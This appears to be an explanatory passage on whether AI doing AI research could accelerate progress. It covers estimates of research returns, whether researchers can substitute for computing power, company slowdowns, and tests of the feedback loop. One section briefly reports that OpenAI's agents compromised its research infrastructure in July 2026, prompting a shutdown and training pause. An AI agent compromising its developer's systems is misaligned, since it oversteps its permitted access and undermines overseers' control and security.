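Other researchers have estimated *r* for particular kinds of software by comparing growth in effort with growth in efficiency. Epoch AI estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought used their judgement to adjust such figures for the rest of AI research, and settled on a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central estimate suggests a slight acceleration if AI does all the research, but the range is too wide to rule out a strong acceleration or a steady slowdown.

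The measures of effort are also weak, because staff counts include people who do no research and counts of published papers miss the work that companies keep secret.

Ideas have usually become harder to find, but there is no single historical value for *r*. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that research effort had to keep rising to maintain steady progress in fields from farming to computer chips. Their figures imply an *r* of about 5 for chip density but only about 0.3 for the productivity of the whole US economy, and the value for AI software could be closer to either.

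### Can researchers make up for a lack of chips?

These values of *r* describe a period when companies were adding both researchers and computing power for experiments. If AI multiplied the research labour while computing power stayed the same, progress would depend on how well the extra labour could substitute for more computing power. Experiments use a lot of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and to training that didn't directly produce a released model.

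Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how easily computing can replace researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should shift its spending towards computing when researchers become relatively more expensive. In their basic model, researchers and computing replaced each other well. In a second model, which assumes that researchers must run experiments close to the size of the newest systems, the two hardly replaced each other at all. With so little data, nobody can tell which model is right. Limited computing would stop a software explosion almost at once if the second is right, but would barely slow it if the first is.

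Gundlach and colleagues found a different reason to expect chips to matter. Software efficiency has improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Many new methods therefore help only when a company also trains bigger models. An AI researcher could discover such methods with a fixed supply of chips, but the company couldn't get the full benefit until it had more.

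Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this. If *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing used in training, capability in their example equals *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. When *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing.

The pattern could also have a less discouraging cause. Companies expected to have more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best on large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look instead for methods that need less computing power for a model of a given size, though nobody knows how many they would find.

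AI may also improve only some of the algorithms used in training. The rest would then limit the total gain, much as sequential steps limit how fast a large team can work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI research accelerates for a while and then slows when it reaches the algorithms that AI can't improve.

They also distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate on their own because they are easier to test, but that would not be enough for superintelligence. However, a narrow system might discover, for example, how to make models learn new jobs from very little experience, which would improve broad abilities too.

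### When companies choose to slow down

The pace of AI research now depends partly on decisions about safety. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a training service. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, after early signs that the Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, it further restricted work on it.

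The following week, OpenAI cut the computing power it used for this kind of training on Astra-class models by another 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The restriction therefore slowed work on the most capable model, but most of the chips stayed in use. If the work on other models produced better algorithms, OpenAI could later use them to train models like Astra, so the pause may have delayed progress by less than its full length.

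Such pauses make the data harder to interpret. Training on Astra fell because of a decision, so the fall isn't evidence that the feedback loop was weakening. Researchers' spending on agents reached a record at the same time, so the use of AI in research can grow while training of the best model falls.

Longer slowdowns are possible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a broader slowdown and for regulation. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump rejected new rules. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Local opposition can also limit the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least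 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What would show that the loop is getting stronger?

The most direct test would be for an AI company to randomly assign research teams to an older or a newer model, give each team the same number of chips, and compare how much they improve the company's algorithms. Models one point apart on the index would be too similar, because a 15% difference would be too small to detect amid the variation between projects. With models five points apart, the threshold is about a doubling, which would be much easier to detect. If the gain per point rose with each new generation of models, the loop would be getting stronger.

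Companies could also vary the number of researchers and the amount of computing each team gets, to find out how well one replaces the other. That would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies instead ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers would add almost no progress without more computing, then adding millions of AI researchers wouldn't add much either.

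Outsiders could learn a lot from figures that companies already have. The most useful would be how much computing power each new model took to train, how research spending is split between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances came from AI. With the first two, outsiders could estimate *r* for the years since 2024, for which good data are scarce.

If the feedback loop between AI progress and AI research were strengthening, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability would fall faster than before, by more than growth in staff and chips could explain. AI agents would also keep finding improvements in programs that experts had already optimised, and would need less help with long tasks. If the loop were fading, the computing needed would fall no faster than before, even if companies reported more code, agents and experiments every quarter.
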